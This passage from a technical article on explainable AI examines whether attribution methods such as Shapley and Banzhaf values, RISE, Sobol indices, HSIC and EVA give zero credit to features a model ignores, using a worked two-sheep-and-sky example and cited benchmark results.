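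The Banzhaf value lacks completeness but has a property called 2-efficiency. Merging two features gives a feature whose value is the sum of the two original values. In the first row of the table, regions 1 and 2 have Banzhaf values of 1/4 each, and the region formed by merging them has a value of 1/2. Their Shapley values sum to 2/3, but the merged region's Shapley value is 1/2. Covert and colleagues think the choice between completeness and 2-efficiency may depend on the use. For images, 2-efficiency is attractive because the cut into regions is partly arbitrary, but merging two regions can still change the values of others. In this example, it doubles region 3's Banzhaf value from 1/4 to 1/2.

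The weights can also take groups of features into account. The Owen value, which Naudot and colleagues include in their survey, averages only over orders in which the members of a group are added consecutively. It is still a weighted sum of differences, so it has the null property, and it satisfies completeness by the argument about orders. Suppose region 1 (sheep) and region 3 (sky) form a group. The Owen values of the three regions are then 0.4, 0.4 and 0. The sky scored 0.4 when the perturbation distribution always kept or removed these two regions together. The Owen value avoids this error because some of its masks split the group.

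### What the null axiom adds to Shapley's theorem

Sarpong and Commey outline the usual proof that the Shapley value is the only method that satisfies Shapley's four axioms for every $g$. The proof also shows what the null property contributes.

For every non-empty group $T$, define a simple game $u_T$ whose payoff is 1 if all of $T$ is present and 0 otherwise. Every payoff function $v(S) = g(S) - g(\emptyset)$ is a weighted sum of these games in exactly one way. For the photograph,

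$$v = 0.8\,u_{\{1\}} + 0.8\,u_{\{2\}} - 0.8\,u_{\{1,2\}}.$$

By linearity, we only need the attributions in each $u_T$. Features outside $T$ are null there, so they get 0. Features inside $T$ are interchangeable, so they get equal amounts, and by efficiency each gets $1/|T|$. The attributions are therefore unique. In the photograph, region 1 gets $0.8 - 0.8/2 = 0.4$, and the sky gets 0 because it belongs to none of the three groups.

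Without the null axiom, symmetry still requires one common amount $a$ inside $T$ and another common amount $b$ outside it, and efficiency requires $|T|\,a + (n-|T|)\,b = 1$. One number remains free for every group $T$ smaller than $N$, and the null axiom sets $b = 0$. Many other rules satisfy the remaining three axioms. Four of them give the following attributions for the photograph, all with the correct total of 0.8:

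| Rule | Region 1 (sheep) | Region 2 (sheep) | Region 3 (sky) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Equal division | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Equal surplus division | 0.53 | 0.53 | −0.27 |
| Solidarity value | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.13 |

Equal division splits the total evenly, regardless of what each feature does. Equal surplus division first gives each feature the score change it produces alone (0.8, 0.8 and 0), then splits the remainder evenly. Here the remainder is $0.8 - 1.6 = -0.8$, so the sky receives a negative attribution, which a reader would interpret as evidence against "sheep". The solidarity value replaces each feature's contribution to a group with the average contribution of all the group's members.

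The first three rules differ by a single axiom. In *Null or Nullifying Players*, van den Brink (2007) considered a "nullifying" player, whose presence makes any group worthless. If nullifying players must get zero, instead of null players, the only possible rule is equal division. In *Null, nullifying, or dummifying players*, Casajus and Huettner (2013) showed the same for equal surplus division, using a "dummifying" player, whose presence reduces any group's payoff to the sum of what its members achieve alone and who must get its stand-alone payoff.

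Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano (2026), in *Null Player Neutrality in TU-Games*, weaken the null axiom instead of replacing it. Suppose player $i$ is null in two games with equal totals. Their axiom requires only that adding either game to a third changes $i$'s payoff by the same amount. Together with the other three axioms, and with at least three players, it allows exactly the mixtures

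$$\alpha \times \text{equal division} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{Shapley value},$$

for any real $\alpha$. The sky then gets $0.27\,\alpha$, so only $\alpha = 0$ satisfies the null property. Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues object to the full null axiom on ethical grounds, since as a rule for sharing income it would leave the unemployed with nothing. The objection is reasonable for people. But a patch of sky has no needs, and giving it a share would only misinform whoever reads the map.

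According to *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value*, Shapley's 1953 theorem covered superadditive games, in which two separate groups always achieve at least as much together as they do in total apart. The photograph is not such a game, because each sheep alone raises the score by 0.8 and both together also raise it by only 0.8, but the proof above doesn't need superadditivity. The theorem also requires the axioms to hold for every $g$, though a user with one model and one photograph may not care how a rule behaves elsewhere. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) showed that the axioms need to hold only for games built by adding and subtracting the subgames of the game in question. A subgame is the same game with some players permanently absent, which here means the same photograph with some regions permanently hidden.

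### Deleting null features

A null feature has a Shapley value of zero, and deleting it leaves the other features' Shapley values unchanged. One can therefore delete all null features before computing the Shapley values of the rest. Laberge and Pequignot (2022) call this dummy reduction in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*.

To prove it, delete one null feature $j$ at a time. Write $W(k,n) = k!\,(n-k-1)!/n!$ for the Shapley weight of a group of size $k$. For another feature $i$, pair every group $S$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$ with the group $S\cup\{j\}$. Because $j$ is null, $i$ makes the same difference to both, so their weights add:

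$$W(k,n) + W(k+1,n) = \frac{k!\,(n-k-2)!}{n!}\,\big[(n-k-1)+(k+1)\big] = \frac{k!\,(n-k-2)!}{(n-1)!} = W(k,n-1).$$

The result is the weight for $n-1$ features, so $i$ has the same value as it would if $j$ did not exist. Averaging over orders shows the same thing, because deleting $j$ from a random order leaves a random order of the other features.

The same pairing works for the Banzhaf value, since $2/2^{n-1} = 1/2^{n-2}$. Occlusion is simpler, because deleting $j$ changes neither of the two scores it subtracts. The Shapley and Banzhaf values agree on the photograph because deleting the sky doesn't change the other features' values. Two features are then left, and with two features both methods weight each difference by 1/2.

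Dummy reduction also means the number of null background regions doesn't affect the sheep's scores. Cutting the sky into ten null regions instead of one still gives each sheep 0.4. Under equal division, each sheep's share would fall from 0.27 to 0.07.

Laberge and Pequignot use the lemma to prove that TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for the Shapley values of decision trees, is correct when removed features take fixed replacement values. A tree's output is a sum of terms, one for each path from root to leaf. Each term depends only on the features its path tests, so all other features are null for that term. If a table has 1,000 columns and each path tests at most ten of them, no term needs more than $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ masks. Because Shapley values are linear, the algorithm can add the results for all the terms.

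### Exact zeros from sampled orders

Most models have no such structure, so people estimate Shapley values by sampling. In the simplest scheme, described by Merrick and Taly, one draws random orders of the features, records how much the score changes when each feature is added, and averages the changes for each feature. Sarpong and Commey state in their survey that this estimate is unbiased and that its variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders.

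A null feature's estimate is exactly zero even when only one order is sampled. Suppose the order for the photograph is sky, region 2, region 1. The scores are 0.1 with everything hidden, 0.1 after the sky appears, 0.9 after region 2 and 0.9 after region 1. This order gives estimates of 0 for the sky, 0.8 for region 2 and 0 for region 1. The sky's estimate is correct and would be in any order, because revealing the sky never changes the score. The estimates for regions 1 and 2 are far from their correct value of 0.4, but averaging over more orders moves them toward it. The three estimates sum to exactly 0.8 in every order.

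Random masks without pairing do not give this zero. With 4,000 masks drawn by fair coin tosses, the difference of averages for the sky is typically about 0.01 away from zero, because the masks that keep the sky happen to show a sheep slightly more or less often than the masks that remove it.

However, pairing can make the estimates less accurate for the features that matter. With 64 regions, one order takes 65 model runs, so 4,000 runs cover only 61 orders. If two of the regions are sheep and the rest are null, the typical error for each sheep is then about 0.05. With 4,000 unpaired masks, the error is about 0.009 for each sheep, because every mask helps to estimate every region. The unpaired estimate is still less accurate for the null regions.

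Pairing also works for the Banzhaf value, which can be estimated by drawing random groups without $i$, running the model on each group with and without $i$, and averaging the differences. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) points out that exact Banzhaf values can be computed for tree-based models, so researchers can measure the error of a sampled estimate directly.

The exact zero depends on both runs in a pair using the same replacement values. Many methods draw these values at random from a reference dataset, and Merrick and Taly warn that small samples add uncertainty that existing methods don't quantify. If the two runs use different draws, other hidden features change along with feature $i$, and a feature that the model ignores gets a non-zero difference. Using one draw for both runs restores the zero for ignored features, but not for features that are null only on average. For example, if a model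 returns its single input, which is 0, and the replacement value is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the average masked score is 0 whether the feature is kept or removed. The feature is therefore null and its Shapley value is 0, but every sampled difference is 1 or −1.

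## Methods that average random masks: RISE

RISE averages the model's scores over the masks that keep a feature and subtracts nothing, so it lacks the null property. The way RISE draws its masks determines what score a null feature receives and whether changing the formula can make that score zero.

### How RISE builds a map

For images of 224 × 224 pixels, Petsiuk and colleagues used these steps:

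1. Draw a 7 × 7 grid of ones and zeros, where each cell is 1 with probability $p = 1/2$.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 × 256 pixels by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest grid values.
3. Crop a 224 × 224 window at a random position. This window is the mask.
4. Multiply the image by the mask. Pixels turn black where the mask is 0 and dim where it lies between 0 and 1. Run the model and record its score for the chosen class.
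5. Repeat this $N$ times, multiply each mask by its score, add up the results and divide by $pN$.

They used 4,000 masks for VGG16, an older image classifier, and 8,000 for ResNet50. With $m^{(k)}$ for the $k$-th mask, the attribution of pixel $i$ is

$$S_i = \frac{1}{pN}\sum_{k=1}^{N} g\big(m^{(k)}\big)\,m_i^{(k)}.$$

Petsiuk and colleagues started from a coarse grid for two reasons. Switching pixels on and off independently might change the model's score sharply through tiny changes in the image, as happens with adversarial images. It would also allow $2^{50{,}176}$ possible masks, compared with $2^{49}$ for the coarse grid, and a larger set needs more samples.

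### What the average estimates

Suppose first that every mask entry is 0 or 1. As $N$ grows, $S_i$ approaches $E[g\,m_i]/P(m_i=1)$. The product $g\,m_i$ is zero whenever the mask removes feature $i$, so $E[g\,m_i] = P(m_i=1)\,E[g \mid m_i=1]$, and therefore

$$S_i \to E[g \mid m_i = 1].$$

Petsiuk and colleagues defined importance as this conditional expectation. Covert and colleagues point out that the equality ignores the interpolation step, which produces mask values between 0 and 1.

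If feature $i$ is null and its mask entry $m_i$ is independent of the others, then $g$ is independent of $m_i$, so the feature's attribution is the mean masked score, $E[g]$. In the photograph of two sheep and sky, with $p = 1/2$, this mean is 0.7, which is the attribution the sky received.

The rest of the attribution comes from the feature's own effect. Let $\Delta_i = E[g \mid m_i=1] - E[g \mid m_i=0]$. Since $E[g]$ is a mixture of these two averages with weights $p$ and $1-p$,

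$$E[g \mid m_i = 1] = E[g] + (1-p)\,\Delta_i.$$

Each sheep has $\Delta_i = 0.4$, so its saliency is $0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.9$. If the masks keep each region with probability 0.9 instead, the sheep still get 0.9 but the sky gets 0.892, so the map is almost uniform.

*Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods* (Sakowicz, 2022) demonstrates this on a picture with a dog in one cell, a cat in another and nothing relevant in a third. As the keep probability rose to 0.9, the empty cell's score for "dog" moved closer to the dog cell's score. The cat cell's score stayed low because class probabilities must sum to one, so a visible cat lowers the probability of "dog". The cat cell's $\Delta_i$ is therefore negative, which puts its score below the mean.

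By the formula, the empty cell's credit does not diminish as the number of masks approaches infinity, because $E[g]$ is part of the value that the estimate converges to. Sakowicz, who calls this credit "saliency misattribution", expects it to diminish, but more masks reduce only the chance variation. That variation can be large. In tests on weather models for *GeoXplain* (2026), the correlation between maps from independent draws of masks rose from about 0.06 with 32 masks to 0.68 with 1,024.

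Software often hides the problem by rescaling the map before displaying it. *TriggerNet* (2025), a system for detecting red palm mites, normalises its RISE maps in this way. If the smallest value becomes 0 and the largest 1, the photograph's attributions become (1, 1, 0). The sky gets the correct value of 0, but only because it has the lowest score. On a map with 0.9 for a sheep, 0.7 for the sky and 0.6 for something that counts against "sheep", the same rescaling gives the sky 0.33.

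### When no mask changes the output

Under total invariance, every mask has the same score $c$, and the RISE formula becomes

$$S_i = \frac{c}{p}\,\bar m_i, \qquad \bar m_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k m_i^{(k)}.$$

Here $\bar m_i$ is the pixel's coverage, its average mask value over all the masks drawn. The saliency map is a copy of the average mask and contains nothing about the model or the image. Dividing each pixel's sum by its own coverage, instead of by the constant $p$, gives $c$ at every pixel. The resulting flat map still violates the null property but is unlikely to mislead anyone.

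With enough masks, the choice would not matter, because interpolation averages cells that each have expected value $p$, so every pixel has expected coverage $p$. With 4,000 masks, coverage typically differs from $p$ by about 1%. If a map contains nothing else, rescaling stretches these small differences over the full range of colours.

Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, found maps like this in practice. They applied RISE to ResNet50 and VGG16 on photographs from ImageNet and PASCAL VOC. In about 7.4% of cases, the correlation between the RISE map and the average mask was above 0.8, which they called "degradation". It generally happened when the predicted probability stayed almost the same whichever part of the picture they masked, for example when the object nearly filled the picture.

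Qiu and colleagues blame a bias in mask generation that covers some parts of the image more often than others. Their RISE formula adds up the weighted masks without dividing by coverage, so uneven coverage would show in the maps. But the published steps have no such bias on average, so the unevenness must have come from the finite sample of masks or from a detail of their implementation, such as how it treats the borders. They also report nearly the same map for every degraded image, which chance unevenness would produce only if they reused one set of masks.

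The 0.8 threshold also makes the problem look more all-or-nothing than it is. For any model,

$$S_i = \frac{1}{p}\big[\,\bar g\,\bar m_i + \widehat{\mathrm{Cov}}(g, m_i)\,\big],$$

where $\bar g$ is the average score over the masks drawn and $\widehat{\mathrm{Cov}}$ is the covariance in the sample. The first term is a copy of the average mask and the second contains all the information about which pixels matter. Every RISE map that uses a single divisor therefore contains some of the average mask. In the degraded cases it drowns out the rest.

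Qiu and colleagues addressed a different concern, that masked images look too unlike the training images for the model's scores to be trustworthy. They trained a second network on the same dataset to give each masked image an "inlier score". The score is 1 if the image resembles some known class at least as closely as the original does, and 0 if it resembles one no more closely than a fully grey image does. They multiplied the classifier's score by the inlier score before averaging.

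They judged the maps by two tests. Deletion removes pixels in order, starting with the highest-ranked, and measures the area under the curve of the model's probability. A lower area is better. The pointing game counts how often the top pixel falls inside a human-drawn box around the object. Each cell below gives the result for plain RISE, then for RISE with the inlier score.

| Images and classifier | Deletion, general cases | Pointing, general cases | Deletion, degraded cases | Pointing, degraded cases |
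|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 0.116, 0.113 | 0.958, 0.970 | 0.411, 0.354 | 0.794, 0.952 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.113, 0.112 | 0.978, 0.981 | 0.398, 0.372 | 0.897, 1.000 |
| VOC, ResNet50 | 0.187, 0.212 | 0.876, 0.888 | 0.564, 0.504 | 0.527, 0.926 |
| VOC, VGG16 | 0.106, 0.136 | 0.953, 0.940 | 0.505, 0.528 | 0.720, 1.000 |

In the degraded cases, the top pixel landed on the object much more often, but the deletion results were mixed, and in the general cases on VOC they were clearly worse. Qiu and colleagues also introduced a corrected deletion score, and their method did better in every comparison that used it. This is not independent evidence, because the corrected score and the method use the same inlier score. In a user study with images chosen from those where the two maps visibly differed, 39 participants preferred the new maps.

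The pointing results are also only weak evidence that the new maps describe the classifier. If a classifier returns 0.9 for every image, the corrected map is 0.9 times the sum of the masks weighted by their inlier scores, which is a RISE map of the second network. This map can highlight the object even though the classifier's output does not depend on it.

The 7.4% rate applies to two older networks and one set of masks, and a different number of masks or another keep probability would change it. The formula behind it is still in use. Both *TriggerNet* and *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) divide by $N$ alone. *TriggerNet* also flags images for "saliency drift" if RISE consistently highlights the background, and a leftover average mask could trigger that flag by itself. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational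 Pathology* (2026), a review of explanation methods for pathology images, recommends reporting the number, size and stride of the masks and comparing RISE with other methods. Showing the average mask beside the saliency map would be a more direct check and would require no extra model runs.

### Subtracting the masks that hide the feature

The quantity $\Delta_i$ is the difference of averages that gave the photograph's regions 0.4, 0.4 and 0. The repair known as centring uses $\Delta_i$ as the attribution. *BOREx* (2022) defines saliency this way and credits the definition to Hatakeyama and colleagues, who found that it gives irrelevant pixels scores close to 0.

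If the mask entries are independent, writing out the two averages gives

$$\Delta_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} p^{|S|}(1-p)^{n-1-|S|}\,\big[g(S\cup\{i\}) - g(S)\big].$$

This is a weighted sum of differences, so centred RISE has the null property by the same proof as occlusion and the Shapley value. At $p = 1/2$, centred RISE is the Banzhaf value. *Data Banzhaf* (2022), which measures the worth of training examples instead of pixels, starts from the Banzhaf value and derives the same estimator. This estimator needs fewer runs than sampling pairs, by a factor of $n$, but a null feature's estimate is zero only on average. *Kernel Banzhaf* notes that the estimator can have high variance, since the scores are usually much larger than the differences between them.

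Interpolated masks don't divide neatly into those that keep a pixel and those that hide it, so the natural extension of $\Delta_i$ is $\mathrm{Cov}(g, m_i)/\mathrm{Var}(m_i)$, which equals $\Delta_i$ for binary masks. Computing the covariance means subtracting the average score $\bar g$ from every score before weighting the masks, which needs no extra model runs. Under total invariance, every weight becomes zero, so the map is exactly zero at every pixel, even with few masks and uneven coverage.

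### Leakage between neighbouring regions

Centring gives null features zero only if their mask entries are independent of the entries that matter. Suppose the masks keep regions 1 and 2 of the photograph by independent coin tosses, but region 3 (sky) copies region 2 (sheep) with probability 0.9 and does the opposite with probability 0.1. The sky is still a null feature, because $g$ has not changed. When the sky is visible, both sheep are hidden with probability $0.5 \times 0.1$. When the sky is hidden, the probability is $0.5 \times 0.9$. Hence

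$$E[g \mid m_3 = 1] = 0.9 - 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.86, \qquad E[g \mid m_3 = 0] = 0.9 - 0.8 \times 0.45 = 0.54,$$

and the sky gets $0.86 - 0.54 = 0.32$. This is the sheep's attribution, 0.4, times 0.8, the correlation between the two mask entries. More masks would only estimate 0.32 more precisely. The masks still include every combination of the three regions, so the information needed to clear the sky is there, and a regression on all the mask entries together can recover it.

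RISE creates correlations like this by design. Each cell of the 7 × 7 grid becomes about 37 pixels wide, and nearby pixels take their mask values from the same cells. Treat the random crop as a uniform shift over one cell, and ignore the borders. Two pixels in the same row, $d$ cells apart, then have mask values with correlation

$$\rho(d) = \begin{cases} 1 - \tfrac{3}{2}d^2 + \tfrac{3}{4}d^3 & \text{if } d \le 1,\\[2pt] \tfrac{1}{4}(2-d)^3 & \text{if } 1 \le d \le 2,\end{cases}$$

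and zero beyond two cells. At a distance of 15 pixels the correlation is 0.8, as in the example, and at a full cell it is 0.25. If the score is a weighted sum of the mask values, the centred map is a copy of the true weights blurred by $\rho$. A null pixel is sure of an expected value of zero only if it lies at least two cells, about 73 pixels, from everything the model uses, measured along a row or a column. That is a third of the width of the image.

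*Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (2020) explains the interpolation by noting that a pixel close to an important pixel is often important too. This assumption about images is fair for photographs of animals, but the method applies it to every map, whether or not the model behaves that way. If a classifier relies on a small watermark, the map shows a wide patch around the watermark.

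A finer grid narrows the patch but needs more masks. Sakowicz found that grids with more than 12 cells per side gave noisy maps unless the number of masks exceeded 10,000. Small cells are also less likely to show a whole object at once, and a model may not classify half a goldfish as a goldfish. Sakowicz also tried irregular polygons in place of squares. On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, deletion scores for ResNet50 improved from 0.099 to 0.092, but pointing accuracy fell from 87.3% to 86.0%. Polygons don't remove the leakage, because the pixels well inside a polygon still appear and disappear together.

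### When the ranking is enough

A defender of RISE can reply that people use the map to find the most important pixels and don't need the exact values. The usual tests also ignore the exact values. Deletion and its counterpart insertion, which adds pixels back in order of rank, depend only on the order of the pixels, and the pointing game depends only on the top one. RISE does well on these tests. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, Petsiuk and colleagues report a deletion score of 0.108, against 0.122 for LIME and 0.123 for Grad-CAM, a method that uses the network's gradients. Jia and colleagues tested four types of network on maps of defects in silicon wafers. RISE scored about 0.1 on deletion for all of them, while the methods designed around each network's internals scored between 0.211 and 0.525. These results are good evidence that RISE ranks pixels well, but they don't show whether null features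 receive zero, because adding 0.7 to every pixel's value in the map would leave them all unchanged.

The formula $E[g] + (1-p)\Delta_i$ partly supports the defence. If every feature has the same keep probability, RISE ranks features exactly as centred RISE does. But in a finite sample with a single divisor, the order is reliable only for effects that are large compared with the unevenness in coverage. Suppose the average score is 0.95 with one region visible and 0.94 with another. Just over 1% more coverage for the second region reverses their order, and coverage gaps of that size are common with 4,000 masks.

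Correlated masks can make RISE rank regions in the wrong order, however many masks it averages, and centring doesn't fix this. The sky, with a score of 0.32, would rank above any region with a true effect of 0.1.

A correct ranking places null features below those that support the class and above those that count against it, but it doesn't show where either boundary lies. Scores also can't be compared across images, since 0.7 may be the score of an ignored region in one image and of the decisive region in another. Reporting the mean masked score with the map would fix both problems when masks are independent, because a null feature's expected score then equals that mean.

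## Methods that measure variance or dependence, or search for a mask

An average of differences can be zero for a feature that matters, because the feature may raise the score in some masked images and lower it in others. Squared differences cannot cancel, so a method based on variance can give zero to null features and to no others.

### Variance: the total Sobol index

Sobol indices come from sensitivity analysis, which studies how much each input of a mathematical model contributes to the variation in its output. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, applied them to masked images. Their attribution is the total Sobol index,

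$$T_i = \frac{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(g \mid m_{-i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(g)},$$

where $m_{-i}$ contains every mask entry except $m_i$. For the numerator, fix the other entries, redraw $m_i$ at random and take the variance of the score. Then average this variance over the settings of the other entries.

In the photograph of two sheep and sky, with masks drawn by fair coin tosses, redrawing $m_1$ does not change the score if region 2 is visible. If region 2 is hidden, the score is 0.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, which gives a variance of 0.16. The average variance over these two cases is 0.08. The score's total variance is 0.12, so $T_1 = 0.08/0.12 = 2/3$. The attributions are $(2/3, 2/3, 0)$. They sum to more than 1 because both sheep's attributions include the variance from their interaction.

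If the mask entries are independent and the score varies at all, $T_i$ is zero exactly when $g$ almost surely ignores $m_i$. If $g$ ignores $m_i$, redrawing it produces no variance. Conversely, a variance is never negative, so its average is zero only if it is zero for almost every setting of the other entries. The score then almost surely stays the same when $m_i$ is redrawn, and independence ensures that $m_i$ still takes all its possible values. For on/off masks with keep probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, all $2^n$ masks can occur, so "almost surely" covers every mask and $T_i$ is zero exactly for the null features. A Shapley value can be zero even for a feature that is not null, because positive and negative differences can cancel.

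A feature that changes nothing still gets zero when the mask entries depend on each other. If the sky's mask entry copies region 2's nine times out of ten, the sky still gets zero, whereas centred RISE gave it 0.32. However, a feature that does change the output can also get zero. If regions 1 and 3 are always kept or removed together, fixing $m_3$ also fixes $m_1$, so the sheep in region 1 gets zero.

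Fel and colleagues estimate the numerator from pairs. They draw $N$ masks, copy each one with a new value in entry $i$ only, and average half the squared difference between the two scores. A null feature therefore gets exactly zero from any sample in which the score varies. They used a grid of 11 × 11 regions and $N = 32$, which took 3,936 model runs.

The index becomes 0/0 under total invariance, and the published code divides by the sample variance without checking for this. If the scores differ only by rounding errors that behave like independent noise, the numerator and denominator both estimate the variance of the noise, and every region gets about 1, the highest possible value. Even without noise, the index doesn't measure the size of an effect. If hiding both sheep lowered the score by 0.0001 instead of 0.8, the attributions would still be $(2/3, 2/3, 0)$. Leaving out the division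 solves both problems and keeps the ranking, since all regions share the same denominator.

Enlarging the attribution map can also remove zeros. Fel and colleagues use bilinear interpolation to enlarge the grid of attributions to the size of the image, which gives a null region next to an important one positive values in the half facing the important region.

Variance has no sign, so a region that counts against the class can score as highly as one that supports it. Fel and colleagues therefore tried multiplying $T_i$ by the sign of the change in score when only region $i$ is hidden. In the photograph, hiding either sheep alone doesn't change the score, so the sign is 0 and both sheep get zero. Null features still get zero, but so can features that affect the score. On PASCAL VOC, the signed version had higher pointing accuracy than the unsigned one for VGG16 (89.8% against 87.7%) but lower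 for ResNet50 (86.7% against 89.6%).

A correct zero doesn't guarantee a good ranking of the other features. On film reviews classified by the language model BERT, occlusion scored 0.531 on word deletion and the total Sobol index scored 0.662 (lower is better). Fel and colleagues explain that their masks removed half the words on average, which often destroyed the evidence for the model's decision. When the masks removed far fewer words, the Sobol index's score improved to 0.527.

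### Dependence: HSIC

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures how strongly two random quantities depend on each other. In *Making Sense of Dependence*, Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022) define a feature's attribution as the HSIC between its mask entry and the score. They draw independent on/off masks with keep probability $p = 1/2$.

Let $Y$ and $Y'$ be the scores of two independent masks that keep feature $i$, and $Z$ and $Z'$ the scores of two that remove it. With a kernel that records only whether two mask values are equal, the definition reduces to

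$$H_i = 2p^2(1-p)^2\Big(E[l(Y,Y')] + E[l(Z,Z')] - 2E[l(Y,Z)]\Big).$$

The function $l(y,y') = e^{-(y-y')^2/2\sigma^2}$ measures the similarity of two scores, and Novello and colleagues set $\sigma$ to the median score. The bracket is zero exactly when $Y$ and $Z$ have the same distribution. HSIC therefore detects any change in the distribution of scores, including changes that don't change the average.

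If feature $i$ is null and its mask entry is independent of the others, the scores have the same distribution whether the feature is kept or removed, so $H_i = 0$. In the photograph, $\sigma = 0.9$ and the attributions are about $(0.02, 0.02, 0)$. Under total invariance, all the similarities equal 1, so every feature gets exactly zero.

Unlike the total Sobol index, HSIC satisfies the null property only if regions are masked independently. If the sky's mask value copies that of region 2 nine times out of ten, the distribution of scores differs depending on whether the sky is kept or removed. The sky then gets 0.013, 64% of the value for the sheep in region 2.

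A null feature's estimate from a finite sample also differs from zero. The estimator is never negative, so chance differences between the two sets of scores can only raise the estimate. With 1,536 independent masks, the sky would get about 0.2% of a sheep's value on average.

HSIC gives zero to some features that are not null. Suppose the score is 1 if exactly one of two regions is visible and 0 otherwise (exclusive-or). Switching either region always changes the score. But if each region is kept with probability $p = 1/2$, the score is 1 half the time whether or not region 1 is visible, so it is independent of $m_1$. The same holds for region 2. Both regions therefore get an HSIC of zero, although each has a total Sobol index of 1, the maximum. The zeros depend on $p$. At $p = 0.6$, the score is 1 in 40% of the masks that keep region 1 and in 60% of those that remove it, so HSIC detects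 the region.

Novello and colleagues give a similar example with three variables, where the output is 1 only if variable 1 is low and exactly one of variables 2 and 3 is low. From 10,000 samples, they estimated an HSIC of 0.018 for variable 1 and less than 0.00001 for each of the others. To correct for this, they compute the HSIC of a pair of features and subtract the two individual values. This isolates the interaction only for certain kernels, which *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) derives by splitting HSIC into one term for every group of inputs.

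Interactions of this kind occur in real images. In a photograph of a puma, the interaction between the left and right whiskers had a value of 9.2, compared with 8.2 for the most important single patch. Novello and colleagues chose this image as an illustration, and they note that not all images have significant interactions.

A total HSIC index, which adds up all the terms that include feature $i$, would be zero only for null features. With $p = 1/2$ and a suitable kernel, every term is a squared length, so the total is zero only if every term is zero, in which case the score cannot vary with $m_i$. Novello and colleagues mention this index but found no significant advantage over plain HSIC. On their ResNet50 benchmark, plain HSIC had a deletion score (lower is better) of 0.105, against 0.114 for RISE and 0.121 for Sobol, and took a fifth of RISE's computing time.

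### Worst cases: EVA

EVA, introduced in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (2022), looks for the worst case instead of an average. It allows small changes to the pixels instead of masking them. Let $B$ be the set of allowed changes $\delta$, for example all changes of at most $\varepsilon$ per pixel. Define $F(B)$ as the largest lead that any other class can gain over the predicted class $c$:

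$$F(B) = \max_{\delta \in B,\; c' \neq c}\big[f_{c'}(x+\delta) - f_c(x+\delta)\big].$$

The attribution of feature $i$ is $F(B) - F(B_i)$, where $B_i$ contains the changes in $B$ that leave feature $i$ alone.

Suppose that changing feature $i$ never affects the outputs within $B$. Take a change that attains $F(B)$ and set its entry for feature $i$ to zero. The new change belongs to $B_i$ and gives the same lead, so $F(B_i) \ge F(B)$. Since $B_i$ is a subset of $B$, $F(B_i) \le F(B)$ also holds, so the two are equal and the attribution is zero.

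EVA's published guarantee instead assumes that a unique smallest change $\delta^*$ alters the classification, and that $B$ is just large enough to contain it. A variable is "essential" if $\delta^*$ changes it and "inessential" if not. Inessential variables get zero because $\delta^*$ belongs to $B_i$ as well as to $B$. Essential variables get a positive value because $\delta^*$ is unique, so no change in $B_i$ achieves the same lead.

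Uniqueness is a strong assumption. For example, suppose the lead is $\max(\delta_1, \delta_2) - 1$ with $\varepsilon = 1$. Changing either variable alone can bring the rival class to a tie, so holding one fixed makes no difference and both get zero. A null feature also violates uniqueness if the limit applies to each pixel separately, because changing it along with $\delta^*$ gives another change of the same size and effect. The published guarantee does not cover that case, but the direct argument above does.

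Inessential variables need not be null. If the rival's lead is $\delta_1 - \delta_2^2 - 1$, the unique smallest change that brings it to zero is $(1, 0)$. Variable 2 gets zero although changing it always reduces the rival's lead.

$F(B)$ is intractable for large networks, so EVA replaces it with an upper bound from verified perturbation analysis, which bounds a network's outputs over a set of inputs. Subtracting one upper bound from another can break the null property. Suppose two hidden units both compute $\max(0, x_i)$, and the lead is the difference between them. The lead is always zero, so the feature is null. With $x_i = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, each unit ranges from 0 to 2. A simple interval bound treats the units separately, so its upper bound on the lead is 2. When $x_i$ is fixed, the bound is 0. The null feature therefore gets an attribution of 2. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025)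 reports that tighter bounds gave EVA better scores on fidelity tests.

### Searching for a mask

Fong and Vedaldi call their search for the smallest damaging deletion a "deletion game". It minimises

$$J(m) = \lambda \sum_j (1 - m_j) + g(m),$$

where each $m_j$ can take any value from 0 to 1 and $\lambda > 0$ is the price of deletion. The attribution of feature $j$ is $1 - m_j$, the amount deleted.

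An exchange argument proves the null property. Suppose an optimal mask deletes some of a null feature $i$, so $m_i < 1$. Setting $m_i = 1$ leaves $g$ unchanged and lowers the penalty by $\lambda(1-m_i)$, so the original mask was not optimal. Every optimal mask therefore leaves null features in place, and under total invariance it deletes nothing.

In the photograph, deleting both sheep gives a total of $0.1 + 2\lambda$ and deleting nothing gives 0.9. If $\lambda < 0.4$, the attributions are $(1, 1, 0)$. If $\lambda > 0.4$, deleting nothing gives the lower total, so the sheep get zero too. The opposite "preservation game" is to find the smallest part of the image that keeps the score high. One sheep is enough, so for $\lambda < 0.8$ the attributions are $(1, 0, 0)$ or $(0, 1, 0)$. The exchange argument also applies to this game, with a null feature dropped from the part that stays.

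The proof is about the best mask, but a real search may stop before finding it. Fong and Vedaldi start with a deleted circle in the middle of the image, which may contain null features. Only the deletion penalty, whose weight $\lambda$ they set to $10^{-4}$, restores these features. At their learning rate of 0.1, 300 steps of plain gradient descent would raise a null feature's mask entry by 0.003. They used Adam, which rescales small gradients and would restore the entry in about ten steps if no other term affected it.

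### Smoothness penalties

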